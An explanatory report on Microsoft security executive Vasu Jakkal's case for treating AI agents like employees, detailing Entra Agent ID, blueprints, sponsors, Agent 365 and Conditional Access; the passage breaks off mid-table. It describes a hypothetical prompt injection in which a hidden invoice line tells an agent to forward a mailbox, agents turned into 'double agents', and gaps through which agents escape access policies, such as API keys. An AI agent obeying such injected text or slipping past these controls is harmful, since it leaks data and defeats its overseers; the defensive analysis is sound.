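# Vasu Jakkal on Microsoft's approach to securing and governing AI agents

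## Who Vasu Jakkal is and what she argues about AI agents

Vasu Jakkal was corporate vice president for Microsoft Security until the middle of 2026. From the spring of 2025 she argued in public that organisations should protect AI agents much as they protect employees, by giving each one an identity, limiting what it can access, and monitoring what it does. An AI agent, in this sense, is software built on an AI model that can use tools and take actions, with or without a person approving each step. Microsoft sells products for securing agents in this way, and selling them was part of Jakkal's job, so her argument was also a case for buying such products. The argument may still be right, but her figures in particular are worth tracing to their sources.

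Jakkal's background is in marketing and strategy. She was a marketing vice president at Brocade, a maker of networking equipment, until 2017, and then spent about three years as chief marketing officer of the security company FireEye. She joined Microsoft in July 2020, according to the National Press Foundation. *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal Reveals Security Leadership Role Departure*, an article in the IT trade publication CRN, cites her LinkedIn profile for her duties there. They included overall strategy for a $20 billion business, product positioning, packaging, press relations, and work with engineers on product plans. In 2024 she joined the board of Aptiv, a car-technology supplier.

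On 30 June 2026, the last day of Microsoft's fiscal year, Jakkal announced on LinkedIn that she had decided to leave the company. In July, GeekWire counted her among a series of senior departures from the security division, including the president of identity and network access and the head of the data-security business. As of early December 2026, she appears not to have announced her next job.

### Identities, Zero Trust and prompt injection

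When an employee signs in at work, a system checks the password or fingerprint against a directory record and looks up what that person may open. This record is the employee's digital identity, and it also allows the system to log the person's actions under their name. Software can have such a record too, usually called a service account.

An agent with no identity of its own has to use somebody else's. Jakkal explained the problems with this in CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026), a June interview that contains her fullest version of the argument. She asked whose permissions the agent takes, whether an agent that a colleague shares with you comes with the colleague's permissions, including ones you were never meant to have, and what happens once agents start creating other agents.

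Her answer relies on Zero Trust, an approach to security that grants nobody access merely for being inside the company network. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI end to end* (2026) lists its three principles: verify explicitly, use least privilege, and assume breach. For a hypothetical agent that sorts a company's incoming invoices, verifying explicitly means checking that each request really comes from that agent and fits its permissions. Least privilege means the agent can read the invoice mailbox but not payroll. Assuming breach means running the whole system as though an attacker were already somewhere in it, by keeping logs, watching for odd behaviour and making sure that one compromised part does not give access to the rest.

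Agents have a weakness that ordinary programs lack, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in that material, and the model follows them. For example, an invoice might contain a line in white type telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. An identity check would not stop this, because the request really does come from the invoice agent. Least privilege would limit the attacker to the mailbox, and monitoring would help if somebody noticed the forwarding. Giving an agent an identity provides a basis for defending against such attacks, but does very little to stop them by itself.

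Jakkal refers to four Microsoft products whenever she talks about agents. Entra records who or what may sign in to an organisation's systems and what they may access. Defender detects and blocks attacks. Purview labels sensitive data and controls where it goes. Intune manages devices and the software that runs on them. All four began as tools for protecting people, machines and files, and Jakkal proposed extending them to cover agents.

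### The argument

Jakkal gave speeches and interviews, and she never set the argument out as a proof. Put in order, though, it goes like this:

1. Agents are multiplying, and they act with less and less supervision.
2. They hold access to data and systems, and attackers can manipulate them.
3. Organisations already know how to protect people who hold such access.
4. So agents need comparable protection, and organisations should build it in from the start.

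Jakkal's claim about access and manipulation is the hardest to dispute. In Technology Record's *Majority of Fortune 500 firms now using AI agents*, she says that an agent with too much access or the wrong instructions can become a vulnerability, just as an employee can. This is true even for a company with a single agent, if that agent can read something valuable. Her argument therefore depends on the large adoption figures much less than her habit of quoting them suggests, though they do affect how urgent the problem is.

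Jakkal's argument depends mostly on extending security controls from people to agents. This has practical appeal because security teams already run directories, access rules and logs, and would rather not run a second set. Jakkal told CRN in June that 1.6 million customers used Microsoft Security, that a million of them used four or more of its tools, and that security staff were "not looking for another thing". At this step, her argument is also hard to separate from a sales pitch. "Extend what you have" is sensible advice for a company that already runs on Entra and Defender, but it also means buying more from Microsoft. A company that uses other products can accept all her premises and conclude only that it should give its agents identities and narrow permissions, using any vendor's tools. It is also not settled whether controls designed for employees suit software that may follow instructions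 contained in an invoice.

The best reason for Jakkal's advice to build in controls from the start came from a colleague, Ann Johnson, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft. At the company's Ignite conference in November 2025, Johnson warned that everybody was building agents, and that firms which started governing them late would inherit a sprawl they could not unwind. Microsoft itself had to add some of these controls later. Customers were building agents with its tools before those tools gave every new agent an identity. In a March 2026 interview, *Microsoft Security’s Vasu Jakkal*, CRN asked her why the controls had not come sooner. She replied that Microsoft had begun by securing generative AI in general, and that over the past year, as the number of agents grew, it had realised that it needed to think of them "as a workforce and as people, not just as a technology".

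### How the argument developed

Jakkal first set out her argument in full at the RSA Conference, the security industry's large annual meeting in San Francisco, where Microsoft had scheduled her keynote for 28 April 2025. Most of the talk was about AI agents that do security work, the subject given in the official abstract, RSA Conference's *Security in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). But Friedman's *Microsoft executive calls for security considerations to address agentic artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes her as saying "AI must start with security", and reports that for Jakkal this began with identity and permissions: what agents can do, what they can access and whom they should work with. Digitpatrox's *Governance is an irreplaceable role* (2025), a repost of a report by the business technology site ITPro, adds that agents would need identities, explicit verification and least privilege,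 and that organisations would have to audit them to guard against prompt injection. Jakkal also expected that within two years AI would go from automating repetitive tasks to setting its own sub-goals, and she called governance an irreplaceable role for the people in the audience.

Three weeks later, at its developer conference Build, Microsoft introduced the first product, which gives each agent an identity. Jakkal's launch post, Microsoft (2025), presented it as an extension of Zero Trust and used the phrase "future digital employees" in a passage about connecting the identities to workforce software from ServiceNow and Workday. A journalist wrote more bluntly in ITPro's *Microsoft ramps up zero trust capabilities amid agentic AI push* that agents need treating "like any other employee".

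Another phrase associated with this position is that agents are a "new class of identity". Jakkal did not use it in the launch post or in either of her long 2026 interviews with CRN, and it seems to come from the documentation and commentary around the products. The difference matters somewhat because one might expect a new class of identity to need new controls, whereas Jakkal nearly always argued that the old controls carry over.

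Microsoft's *Inside the Security Forum* (2025) summarises Jakkal's advice to security leaders at Ignite in November 2025. It says that agent risk is a problem to address now, and that identity, data controls, monitoring and oversight have to be foundations and "not retrofits". Chambers, in *Microsoft highlights AI agents, security and infrastructure as 2026 priorities*, quotes her from Microsoft's predictions for 2026 as wanting every agent to have "similar security protections as humans", so that agents do not turn into "double agents".

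In the spring of 2026 her emphasis moved towards visibility. In her RSA Conference keynote that March, she said that organisations must secure agents with the same vigilance as people, and that nobody can protect what they cannot see. ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026) took its headline from the second point. By June she was also concerned about local agents such as OpenClaw, which run on an employee's own computer, where the IT department may never learn of them. In that month's interview she described three steps for securing agents. An organisation first gives the agent an ID, so that it knows which agent it is dealing with. It then audits the agent's permissions. Finally, it sets rules that decide access in real time according to the agent's role, so that access ends when the task does.

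Cyber Magazine (2026) published one of her last interviews in August, when she was already a former vice president. In it, she said, "We need to treat these agents like humans."

Her wording got stronger over those sixteen months, from "similar" protections to "the same vigilance" to "like humans", but the measures she described barely changed. Right after the line in *Cyber Magazine*, she explains that agents will need identities with the right privileges so that they cannot reach everything, as she had said in April 2025. She was probably most precise in an early 2026 blog post, quoted by Chambers (2026) in *Mind the gap*, when she said agents should meet the same standards as "employees or service accounts". By including service accounts, she acknowledges that companies have been giving identities to software for years.

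"Double agent" is a looser term. In the March interview with CRN, it had the fairly specific meaning of an agent that becomes an insider risk because an attacker has manipulated it through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. In *Cyber Magazine* she also included jailbreaks, where someone tries to persuade a model to break its rules. The magazine's paraphrase treats "double agent" and "prompt injection" as synonyms, although prompt injection is an attack and a double agent is its result. In the predictions for 2026, a double agent is just an agent "carrying unchecked risk", which could describe almost any badly managed software. The spy metaphor also suggests a change of loyalty, but in a prompt injection the agent keeps following instructions, some of which now come from an attacker. ITPro reported from the March keynote that Microsoft had already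 observed double agents, but gave no number or example.

### Where her figures come from

Jakkal usually supported the claim that agents are multiplying with the same three numbers.

The largest figure is 1.3 billion agents by 2028, a forecast by the market research firm IDC. In a footnote to its account of the Ignite forum, Microsoft attributes the forecast to an IDC "Info Snapshot" from May 2025, which Microsoft sponsored. Coverage that repeats the figure tends to omit the sponsorship, and neither ITPro nor Chambers mentions it. Jakkal called the number "theoretical" in June 2026, which is fair, because it is one firm's expectation from the spring of 2025 and nobody can check it until 2028. It is also a poor measure of danger, because under a broad definition a bot that answers questions about holiday allowance counts the same as an agent that can pay suppliers. Jakkal did once give an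 actual count, telling CRN in March 2026 that Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, had more than 500,000 of them in its inventory about four months after its announcement.

Jakkal also says that 80% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, already use agents. The figure is in the title of her 10 February post, *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026), which introduced a Microsoft report named *Cyber Pulse*. It is a narrow measurement. According to a footnote in Microsoft's March post, it comes from the company's own usage data on agents that customers had built with two of its tools, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, and that were in use during the last 28 days of November 2025. That is decent evidence that agent-building has reached most very large American companies, but it does not show how many agents each company had, or whether they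 did anything riskier than look up documents. As far as the footnote shows, a company could count toward the 80% with one small agent in one department. The figure may also understate overall agent use, since it leaves out everything built with other vendors' tools. *Mind the gap* later describes the 80% as companies whose agents "access corporate data and act across business systems", which is more than the footnote supports.

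The 29% figure for unsanctioned use is the shakiest, because Microsoft and Jakkal have described it in three different ways:

- In the *Cyber Pulse* report, Microsoft wrote that 29% of employees had turned to unsanctioned AI agents for work.
- In March 2026 Jakkal told CRN that 29% of "organizations and leaders" were using unsanctioned AI, and credited the company's Data Security Index.
- In June she told CRN that 29% of the organisations surveyed said their employees were using unsanctioned AI tools.

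These are very different claims. In a firm of 10,000 people, the first would mean that about 2,900 employees use unapproved agents. The third would be true if a single employee used an unapproved chatbot, which is an AI tool but not necessarily an agent.

The 29% comes from a survey of data security leaders, not ordinary employees. Microsoft says it polled 1,725 of them in 2025, which matches the study in its *2026 Data Security Index* (2026). The research agency Hypothesis Group carried out that study for the company in ten markets, including the United States, Brazil, India and Korea. The published descriptions don't make clear whether 29% is the share of security leaders who reported unsanctioned use or their estimate of how common it is among staff. Either way, the respondents were the people employees would be hiding it from. The survey is reasonable evidence that security leaders believe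 they have a problem with shadow agents, Microsoft's term for agents used without the IT department's knowledge, but it is close to a guess as a measure of how many such agents exist.

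## Build 2025: giving each agent its own identity

Jakkal announced Entra Agent ID on 19 May 2025, as Microsoft's Build conference opened. In Microsoft's launch post, she wrote that agents made in Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry now automatically received identities in the customer's Entra directory. Copilot Studio is a tool for building agents with little or no code, and Foundry is a platform for software developers. She compared the identity to the vehicle identification number (VIN) that a carmaker etches into each new car and registers before shipping it. An agent's identity is useful in much the same way as a VIN, which lets police identify a car but doesn't prevent theft or bad driving.

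Microsoft also planned to connect Agent ID to ServiceNow's AI Platform and Workday's Agent System of Record, so that agents managed in those systems would get identities automatically. In the same post, Microsoft announced that it was extending Purview's data controls to agents from Microsoft tools and to custom AI apps, and adding Defender's security recommendations and threat alerts to Foundry.

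Jakkal explained why security starts with identity by citing about 7,000 password attacks per second and saying that identity-based attacks account for nearly 80% of breaches. The password figure has little relevance to agents, whose identities have no passwords to guess, and she gave better reasons a year later.

### Why identity comes first

In June 2026, Jakkal raised questions with CRN about shared agents and agents that create other agents. Those questions are hard to answer unless each agent has its own record. She said "it would be chaos" if employees had no unique identifier when they logged in.

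Jakkal's three steps are to give each agent an ID, audit its permissions, and then set access rules, which Entra calls Conditional Access. The ID comes first because the other two steps depend on it. If six agents share one account, an auditor can review only the account's permissions, and a rule that blocks one agent blocks all six. But a company that stops after assigning IDs has little more than a list of its agents.

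The public preview that customers got in May 2025 was roughly a list of agents. In *Announcing Microsoft Entra Agent ID* (2025), Alex Simons, who ran Entra at the time, described it as a unified directory of agents, acknowledged that customers needed "more than just visibility", and promised further controls over the next six months. Even a list had some value at Microsoft's scale. Simons said in CRN's *5 Things To Know On Microsoft Entra Agent ID* (2025) that the company was running 27,000 agents internally and had added 5,000 of them in the past few weeks.

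An independent review, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches Agent Management in the Entra Admin Center* (2025), found that administrators could list agents and edit a few properties. The reviewer could change an agent's notes and logo but not its display name. This was a nuisance because Copilot Studio generated names that meant nothing to people.

The identities were also less individual than the VIN comparison implied. Customers replying to Simons's post reported that their Foundry agents did not appear in the list. One of them worked out that Foundry was creating an identity for each project, not for each agent in it, as Topedia's *Get insights into Microsoft Entra Agent ID apps with Microsoft Graph* explains. Copilot Studio did create a separate record for each agent, but Microsoft now says that Entra treats those older records as standard applications, not AI agents. Copilot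 Studio did not begin creating true agent identities for all new agents until 18 March 2026. The Agent ID platform left preview the following month, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026).

Microsoft at first offered no way to convert older Copilot Studio agents to Agent IDs, so customers had to rebuild each one by hand. It advised them not to rebuild heavily used agents because doing so might break them, so the agents that mattered most to a business were likely to wait longest for Agent IDs. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Entra Diff's tracker of Microsoft's documentation and customer notices, dates the start of self-service migration to 24 August 2026 and of automatic migration to September. Agents from Agent Builder, Microsoft's simpler tool, do not use Agent IDs, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*. Jakkal's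 figure of 80% of the Fortune 500 includes companies that use Agent Builder agents.

### Blueprints and the Sales Assistant example

Microsoft released the fuller design after Build, as part of a much larger preview at Ignite in November 2025. *Surfing the AI Wave* (Simons, 2025) presented blueprints, sponsors and access policies as part of that preview. The description below follows Microsoft's documentation as of late 2026.

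An agent identity is a special kind of service principal, the record that Entra uses for a piece of software. It has an identifier and a display name, but no password, key or other credential of its own. A template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains access tokens for the agent. Systems use these short-lived digital passes to check who is making a request and what they may do. A blueprint can have many agent identities, each of which belongs only to that blueprint.

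Because an agent has no password under this arrangement, attackers who manipulate it through the text it reads can't trick it into revealing one. But anyone who stole a blueprint's credential could request tokens for every agent under it. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* warns against using a stored secret as that credential in production. Microsoft prefers a managed identity, a type of account whose credentials Azure stores and replaces automatically.

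Microsoft illustrates blueprints with a fictional company, Contoso, that uses an agent called Sales Assistant. The blueprint records the agent's name, its publisher, the roles it might offer, such as "sales rep", and permissions such as reading the signed-in user's calendar. Contoso's sales teams then deploy five copies, one each for North America, South America, enterprise customers, small and medium businesses, and startups. Each copy gets its own identity from the same blueprint.

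If only the startup agent misbehaves, an administrator can now disable its identity and leave the other four running. If the Sales Assistant software itself is at fault, disabling the blueprint stops all five agents and prevents anyone from creating another. The administrator can also set one access policy for the whole group or revoke a permission from all five at once.

Contoso would have to set this up itself, because neither of Microsoft's main tools for building agents seems to do so by default. Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience* explains that each new Foundry agent gets its own blueprint, so five sales agents would have five blueprints unless the developer supplied a shared one. By contrast, Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* describes a general blueprint for Copilot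 Studio agents, which would group the sales agents with, say, an agent that answers questions about parental leave. Disabling that blueprint to stop the sales agents would presumably stop the parental leave agent too.

### One request, from token to log entry

Suppose the North America agent runs in Foundry and needs a file of regional sales figures from Azure Storage overnight, when no user is present. Microsoft describes an exchange that goes roughly like this:

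1. The service running the agent presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the agent identity it wants to act as.
2. Entra checks the credential and returns a first token, which is useful only for obtaining another one.
3. The service presents this first token and asks for access to Azure Storage. Entra confirms that the blueprint is the agent's parent, applies any relevant Conditional Access rules, and issues an access token.
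4. The agent's tool sends the access token with its request. Azure Storage validates the token, looks up the roles that an administrator has assigned to this agent identity, and grants or refuses access.
5. Entra records the sign-in, and an administrator can later filter the log to show only agents.

The access token names the agent, the system it is trying to access, and the parent blueprint. Microsoft recommends that systems receiving the token log the blueprint but not grant access based on it, since that would let in every agent created from that blueprint. The token also expires at a fixed time, which in Microsoft's sample is about eight hours after it becomes valid. This is looser than Jakkal's description of access that ends when the agent finishes its work.

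The sign-in entry would show an investigator that the North America agent requested access to Azure Storage at a given time, but not why it did so, or what it did with the sales figures. The entry would look the same if somebody had manipulated the agent into fetching the file.

Entra keeps a separate audit log for changes to the directory, such as the creation of an agent identity. Microsoft's logging page describes a field that marks agents in this log. Microsoft's FAQ says the log does not distinguish agents by default and tells administrators to look up each object's ID, but the FAQ is probably out of date, because the logging page lists the field among recent changes.

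### Whose permissions the agent uses

The overnight request is the simplest case, because the agent acts under its own permissions. Agents can also act for a signed-in user, or use a second account that resembles an employee's. The token identifies both the subject, whose access is being used, and the actor, which is making the request.

| How the agent acts | Subject | Actor | What limits its access |
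|---|---|---|---|
| Under its own permissions | The agent identity | The agent identity | The agent's own roles and permissions |
| For a signed-in user | The user | The agent identity | The user's access and the permissions delegated to the agent |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | The agent identity | The permissions delegated to the agent |

The user account is optional and exists because some systems accept only user accounts. Microsoft says a Copilot Studio agent must have one to get data from Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. The account cannot sign in independently of the agent identity. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security company Semperis, decoded a token for such an account. Consistent with Microsoft's documentation, it listed the user account as the subject and the agent identity as the application making the request.

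These distinctions only partly answer Jakkal's questions about shared agents. If a colleague shares an agent with you and it acts for you as a signed-in user, it can reach only what you can, however much access the colleague has. If the agent acts under its own permissions, the token contains no user. A sales agent with access to every customer contract could then show those contracts to a junior employee who could not open them directly. Only narrow permissions or checks built into the agent would prevent that. This is why Jakkal's second step, the audit, matters at least as much as her first.

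A single Conditional Access policy aimed at the agent identities of all five Sales Assistants would not cover every request they make. Entra Diff records that such policies do not apply when an agent acts for a signed-in user, because Entra evaluates the user instead. This exception includes the permission in Microsoft's own example, reading the signed-in user's calendar. The administrator would also need a policy covering the users.

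The design also doesn't fully settle how to handle agents that create other agents. Microsoft explains that any system with a blueprint's working record in the directory can create new agent identities, which can inherit the blueprint's permissions. Microsoft recommends limiting what they inherit to a short list, because under the broader setting every delegated permission later added to the blueprint passes to its agents automatically. A new agent's token identifies its blueprint but has no field for the agent that prompted the new agent's creation. Microsoft's developer guidance also recommends but doesn't require one identity per agent, so a developer could run a team of temporary agents under a single identity, which would bring back the shared account problem.

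### The sponsor

Each agent identity has a field for a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. The sponsor decides whether the organisation still needs the agent, requests access for it and, during a security incident, helps judge whether its behaviour is normal. A separate, optional owner handles technical work such as managing credentials. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), sponsors can disable an agent but cannot turn it back on. A sponsor who disables one by mistake therefore needs help from an owner or administrator.

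Microsoft's pages differ on whether an agent must have a sponsor. The main design page says that agent identities "can have" one, and the management page says that each "should have" one. But *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* describes the sponsor as "not optional", and the most detailed account, the page on administrative roles, requires one when somebody creates an agent identity or a blueprint. A user who creates an agent without naming a sponsor normally becomes the sponsor, while an automated service has to name one. Entra probably enforces the requirement at creation but does not guarantee that an agent will always have a suitable sponsor afterwards. Microsoft is now previewing policies that set a minimum number of sponsors and ask them to reconfirm their agents periodically, which would be largely unnecessary if the original requirement were enough.

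Microsoft says that when a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra automatically transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. An administrator has to set up workflows to email the manager and any cosponsors about the change. Microsoft also offers a workflow task that transfers sponsorship when somebody leaves or changes jobs. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such workflows the transfer happens silently. A manager could therefore become accountable for an agent they have never heard of, and find out only when it causes trouble.

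### How far the comparison with employees goes

Much of the design follows the way companies manage staff. An agent has its own entry in the directory, its own permissions and its own history in the logs. An agent with a user account can even have a manager, who sees it listed among their direct reports.

The comparison between agents and employees is weakest for logging in to work, which is where Jakkal began. Agents cannot use Entra's sign-in pages, so they cannot use single sign-on, which lets employees open many applications with one login. They also have no passwords or authenticator apps, and depend on a blueprint they share with other agents. A company may well want to suspend all its sales agents at once if they run the same faulty software, though it has no such switch for its sales representatives. Removing an agent is also less tidy, because deleting its identity leaves any associated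 user account in the directory, unable to sign in but not marked as disabled, until somebody removes it by hand.

Simons used both comparisons. At launch he called agents "digital teammates", but by December 2025 he was telling customers that they could not look after agents individually, as they would pets, and should think of them as a school of fish. The second image fits blueprints better. On ordinary Entra accounts, the sponsor field is mainly for guests from other organisations. In that respect an agent resembles a visitor who is allowed into the building because a member of staff has agreed to answer for them.

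## Ignite 2025: listing, limiting and monitoring agents

Microsoft announced Agent 365 on 18 November 2025, at its Ignite conference in San Francisco. The product lists agents, limits their access and monitors what they do, which are the parts of Jakkal's advice that an identity alone does not cover. Her post that day, *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era*, began with questions she said security leaders were asking about how to onboard and govern agents, protect the data agents use, defend agents from attack, and monitor them so that they don't turn into double agents. They also asked how agents could help with defence. These are sensible questions, though each also matches something Microsoft was launching that week.

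Jakkal said security must be "ambient and autonomous", like the AI it protects, a phrase Microsoft used again at the RSA Conference in March 2026. In practice, "ambient" means that Microsoft builds controls into tools people already use. Developers see Defender's alerts inside Foundry, for example, and IT administrators find agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center. "Autonomous" means that some controls act without waiting for a person, as when Defender blocks a prompt injection. Two weeks before Ignite, Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's security chief, had used "ambient security" to mean something executives create by making security a daily priority, so the word doesn't seem to have had a settled meaning even inside the company.

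### The five parts of Agent 365

At launch, customers could get Agent 365 only through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. They also needed at least one Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI*.

Jakkal called the registry a complete inventory of agents, but at launch it covered only agents with Agent IDs and agents the organisation registered itself. Support for shadow agents was "coming soon", so the registry left out the agents an IT department was least likely to know about. Earlier in the same post, Jakkal wrote that security teams could "now" detect shadow agents. She may have meant a separate Entra tool, then in preview, that monitors networks for unapproved AI services.

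She also wrote that administrators could quarantine an unsanctioned agent, so that users could not find it and it could not connect to other agents or company resources. Microsoft's documentation for the preview described a weaker measure, in which an administrator manually moved the agent into a "quarantined" collection that limited what it could discover. Collections governed discovery, while separate groups controlled access. A quarantined agent that already had permission to open a payroll folder, and knew where to find it, could presumably still have opened it.

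Microsoft retired the Entra pages for the registry and its collections on 1 May 2026, as Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026) explains. Administrators now use the Microsoft 365 admin center, where they can block an agent or give it a new owner. But Microsoft explains that blocking an agent built in Foundry or SharePoint affects only its availability in Copilot Chat. To stop a Foundry agent that runs overnight, an administrator would probably have to disable its identity in Entra, an option Microsoft covers in *Disable agent identities in your tenant*.

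Access control begins with policy templates. A security team writes the rules once, and IT staff apply them to each new agent. By May 2026 the templates could combine rules from Entra, Purview, Defender and SharePoint, according to *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026). An administrator can review the permissions and data an agent requests before publishing it to colleagues, and can allow or block individual tools, such as the connector an agent uses to schedule Teams meetings.

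Administrators can visualise their agents with a dashboard and a map. The dashboard shows how many agents the organisation has registered, how many people use them, how long they run and which have no owner. The map groups agents by platform and shows how a selected agent connects to others. Jakkal had described a complete map that also included users and company resources, but the May 2026 version that Pozin and Baroudi describe shows only links between agents. The complete map would be more useful after an attack, because an investigator needs to know what a hijacked agent could reach.

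Interoperability makes agents more useful, but it is not really a security control. It gives agents access to Work IQ, which supplies an organisation's data, relationships and context, and lets them work in Outlook, Word and Excel. This also gives a manipulated agent more to leak. The software kit for developers who build agents with other companies' tools does help with security. Microsoft (2025) listed Adobe, SAP, ServiceNow and Workday among the partners whose agents would join.

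The fifth part, security, brings in Defender and Purview. Defender checks agents for excessive permissions and bad settings, and at launch a preview feature could block prompt injections against Copilot Studio agents as they happened. *Security as the core primitive* (Oberoi, 2025), a companion post from Microsoft, listed agent-specific threat detections as "coming soon", along with a security dashboard that Jakkal described in the present tense. By May 2026 Purview could stop an agent from emailing a confidential file outside the company. In the earlier invoice example, that might prevent the worst of the damage even if the agent obeyed the hidden instruction.

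Forrester's *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025) noted confusion about which product to use when, because agents could be managed with either Agent 365 or Agent HQ, which was announced a few weeks earlier at GitHub's conference.

### Applying Zero Trust to agents

The three Zero Trust principles correspond fairly well to controls in Agent 365.

Conditional Access handles explicit verification and can consider risk signals. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation*, from March 2026, describes how Defender looks for signs that someone has compromised an agent, Entra assesses the risk to the agent's identity, and Purview watches for risky data handling.

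Administrators can apply least privilege with access packages, which are bundles of permissions with an end date. A package can give an agent access to only part of what its user can reach. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) also began previewing temporary privileged access for agents, which gives an agent a powerful role only when a task calls for it. This is the closest Microsoft has come to Jakkal's idea of access that ends when the task does.

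To apply the principle of assumed breach, security staff can search Agent 365's logs for dangerous configurations, such as an agent whose tools run with its maker's credentials. Anyone who uses that agent may gain some of the maker's access, the problem Jakkal raised about agents shared by colleagues. Defender can also block a single action, such as sending an email, when an agent behaves suspiciously. These detection and blocking tools were still in preview when Agent 365 went on general sale.

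Microsoft acknowledges in its guidance that policies designed for users can miss the ways agents obtain tokens, that agents often accumulate broad permissions, and that their identities can outlast their owners' involvement. In June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI*, the company added checks for AI to its standalone Zero Trust Assessment so that organisations could look for such gaps in their own settings.

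### How Conditional Access decides

When the sales agent in the earlier example requests a token to open its file in Azure Storage, Entra looks for policies that match both the agent and the system it is trying to access. Each policy is an if-then rule; for example, one might block any agent that Entra rates as high risk. If the agent fails a requirement, Entra refuses the token and the agent can't open the file.

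Entra repeats the check whenever it issues or refreshes a token. If an agent's risk rating rises just after the agent gets a token, that token may keep working until it expires. According to Microsoft's documentation, some systems can partly remedy this by reacting to certain events in near real time.

An organisation can write a rule that blocks every agent except those it has approved. Microsoft recommends starting in report-only mode, so that administrators can see what the rule would do before they enforce it. Administrators can also label agents, for example by department, and write a rule that automatically covers new agents with the same label.

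Conditional Access has several gaps beyond the exception for agents that act for a signed-in user:

- An agent that reaches a system with an API key, a fixed code that works like a password, never asks Entra for a token, so no policy applies.
- Policies for agents do not apply while an organisation uses security defaults, Microsoft's preset basic protections.
- A policy for all users leaves out the user accounts that belong to agents, and so does a policy for agent identities. Administrators can target those accounts only as a single group, according to Microsoft's instructions.
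- Entra does not apply the policies when a blueprint creates a new agent identity.

The API key is probably the most serious gap, because a developer in a hurry can use one without meaning to avoid the rules. Even where Conditional Access applies, an attacker who has manipulated the sales agent can still get the sales file unless something about the request has already raised the agent's risk rating.

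### Bell's containment and alignment

On 5 November 2025, Bell had proposed a broader approach called "Agentic Zero Trust" in Microsoft's *Beware of double agents*. He started from the confused deputy, a security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate access. He divided the defence into containment and alignment, and credited that pairing to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

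Containment means applying least privilege to an agent and monitoring everything it does. Bell added that Microsoft does not allow an agent it cannot monitor to operate in its environment. Alignment means keeping an agent to its intended purpose. He wrote that organisations should use only agents "trained to resist attempts at corruption", with protections in both the model and its prompts.

Bell argued that containment and alignment would both sound familiar to security teams because they match some basic principles of Zero Trust. Containment clearly does, but alignment fits less well, because Zero Trust involves planning for the failure of anything an organisation relies on, whereas alignment aims to make the agent itself more reliable. Bell's practical advice mostly concerned containment. He told companies to give every agent an ID and an owner, monitor its inputs and outputs, and keep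 it in an approved environment. He also told them to document each agent's purpose, which was the step closest to alignment. He did not explain how a customer could check that a model's training had made it resistant to manipulation.

Jakkal's post, two weeks later, was almost entirely about containment. The registry, access rules, monitoring and prompt injection filter all work from outside the agent. She asked how to ensure that agents were trustworthy, but wrote nothing about how to train a model or write its prompts. Oberoi's companion post came somewhat closer to those subjects, describing tools in Foundry that let developers evaluate models and monitor whether agents stay on task.

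There is a reasonable case for Jakkal's emphasis. Most companies buy their models and can't retrain them, but they can decide which folders an agent may open. Containment also limits the damage when alignment fails. But it does much less to prevent harm that an agent can do within its permissions. An agent that emails customers needs permission to send those emails, so the company depends on its model and prompts, or on a filter that catches bad messages, to keep it from sending the wrong thing.

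### From early access to 50 million agents

Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Its announcement listed agents that work in the background under their own permissions as generally available. Pozin and Baroudi noted the same day that Conditional Access and identity risk detection for such agents were still in preview. The finished versions of these controls covered agents acting for users, and mostly extended rules that customers already had for people.

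Microsoft also began to deliver its promised detection of shadow agents in May. Customers in the early-access programme could see which Windows computers were running OpenClaw and block common ways of running it. Microsoft planned to add other local agents, including GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. It scheduled a public preview for June that would trace a local agent's connections to identities and cloud systems, limit what the agent could do, and block malicious behaviour as it happened. A separate new preview imported lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's platforms.

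The move out of Entra meant that organisations that had registered agents through the old programming interface would have to register them again through a new one, according to Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*.

By Ignite 2026, on 17 November, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since the May launch, according to Microsoft (2026). That is about a hundred times the figure Jakkal gave in March. Some of the increase probably comes from Agent 365 finding and importing agents that already existed, and the total doesn't show how many are active. Still, it suggests that large organisations would struggle to keep a list of their agents by hand.

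At the same event, Microsoft extended Agent IDs to agents from Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, with the rollout due to finish in December. Previously, an administrator might have seen such an agent in the registry but been unable to manage its identity in Entra. Even with an Agent ID, Conditional Access protects only systems that rely on Entra, and a Salesforce agent working with records inside Salesforce may never need an Entra token.

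Microsoft also announced a preview of a continuously updated risk rating for each agent, and a way for companies with several Entra directories to manage agents across all of them. New controls let security staff restrict a risky local agent without cutting off the employee whose computer it runs on. Another addition tracks what agents cost and whether they are worth it, which Jakkal's 2025 list did not cover.

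### What the controls cost

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month. Microsoft also includes it in Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 bundle with Copilot, the Entra Suite and the advanced security tools of its E5 plan. Licences cover people who manage agents, sponsor them or use them for work, and the agents need none of their own. For a company with 1,000 such people, the standalone product would cost $180,000 a year at list price.

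Some controls need another licence as well, which many large customers will already have. Microsoft's documentation gives these requirements:

| Control on agents | Licence needed in addition to Agent 365 |
|---|---|
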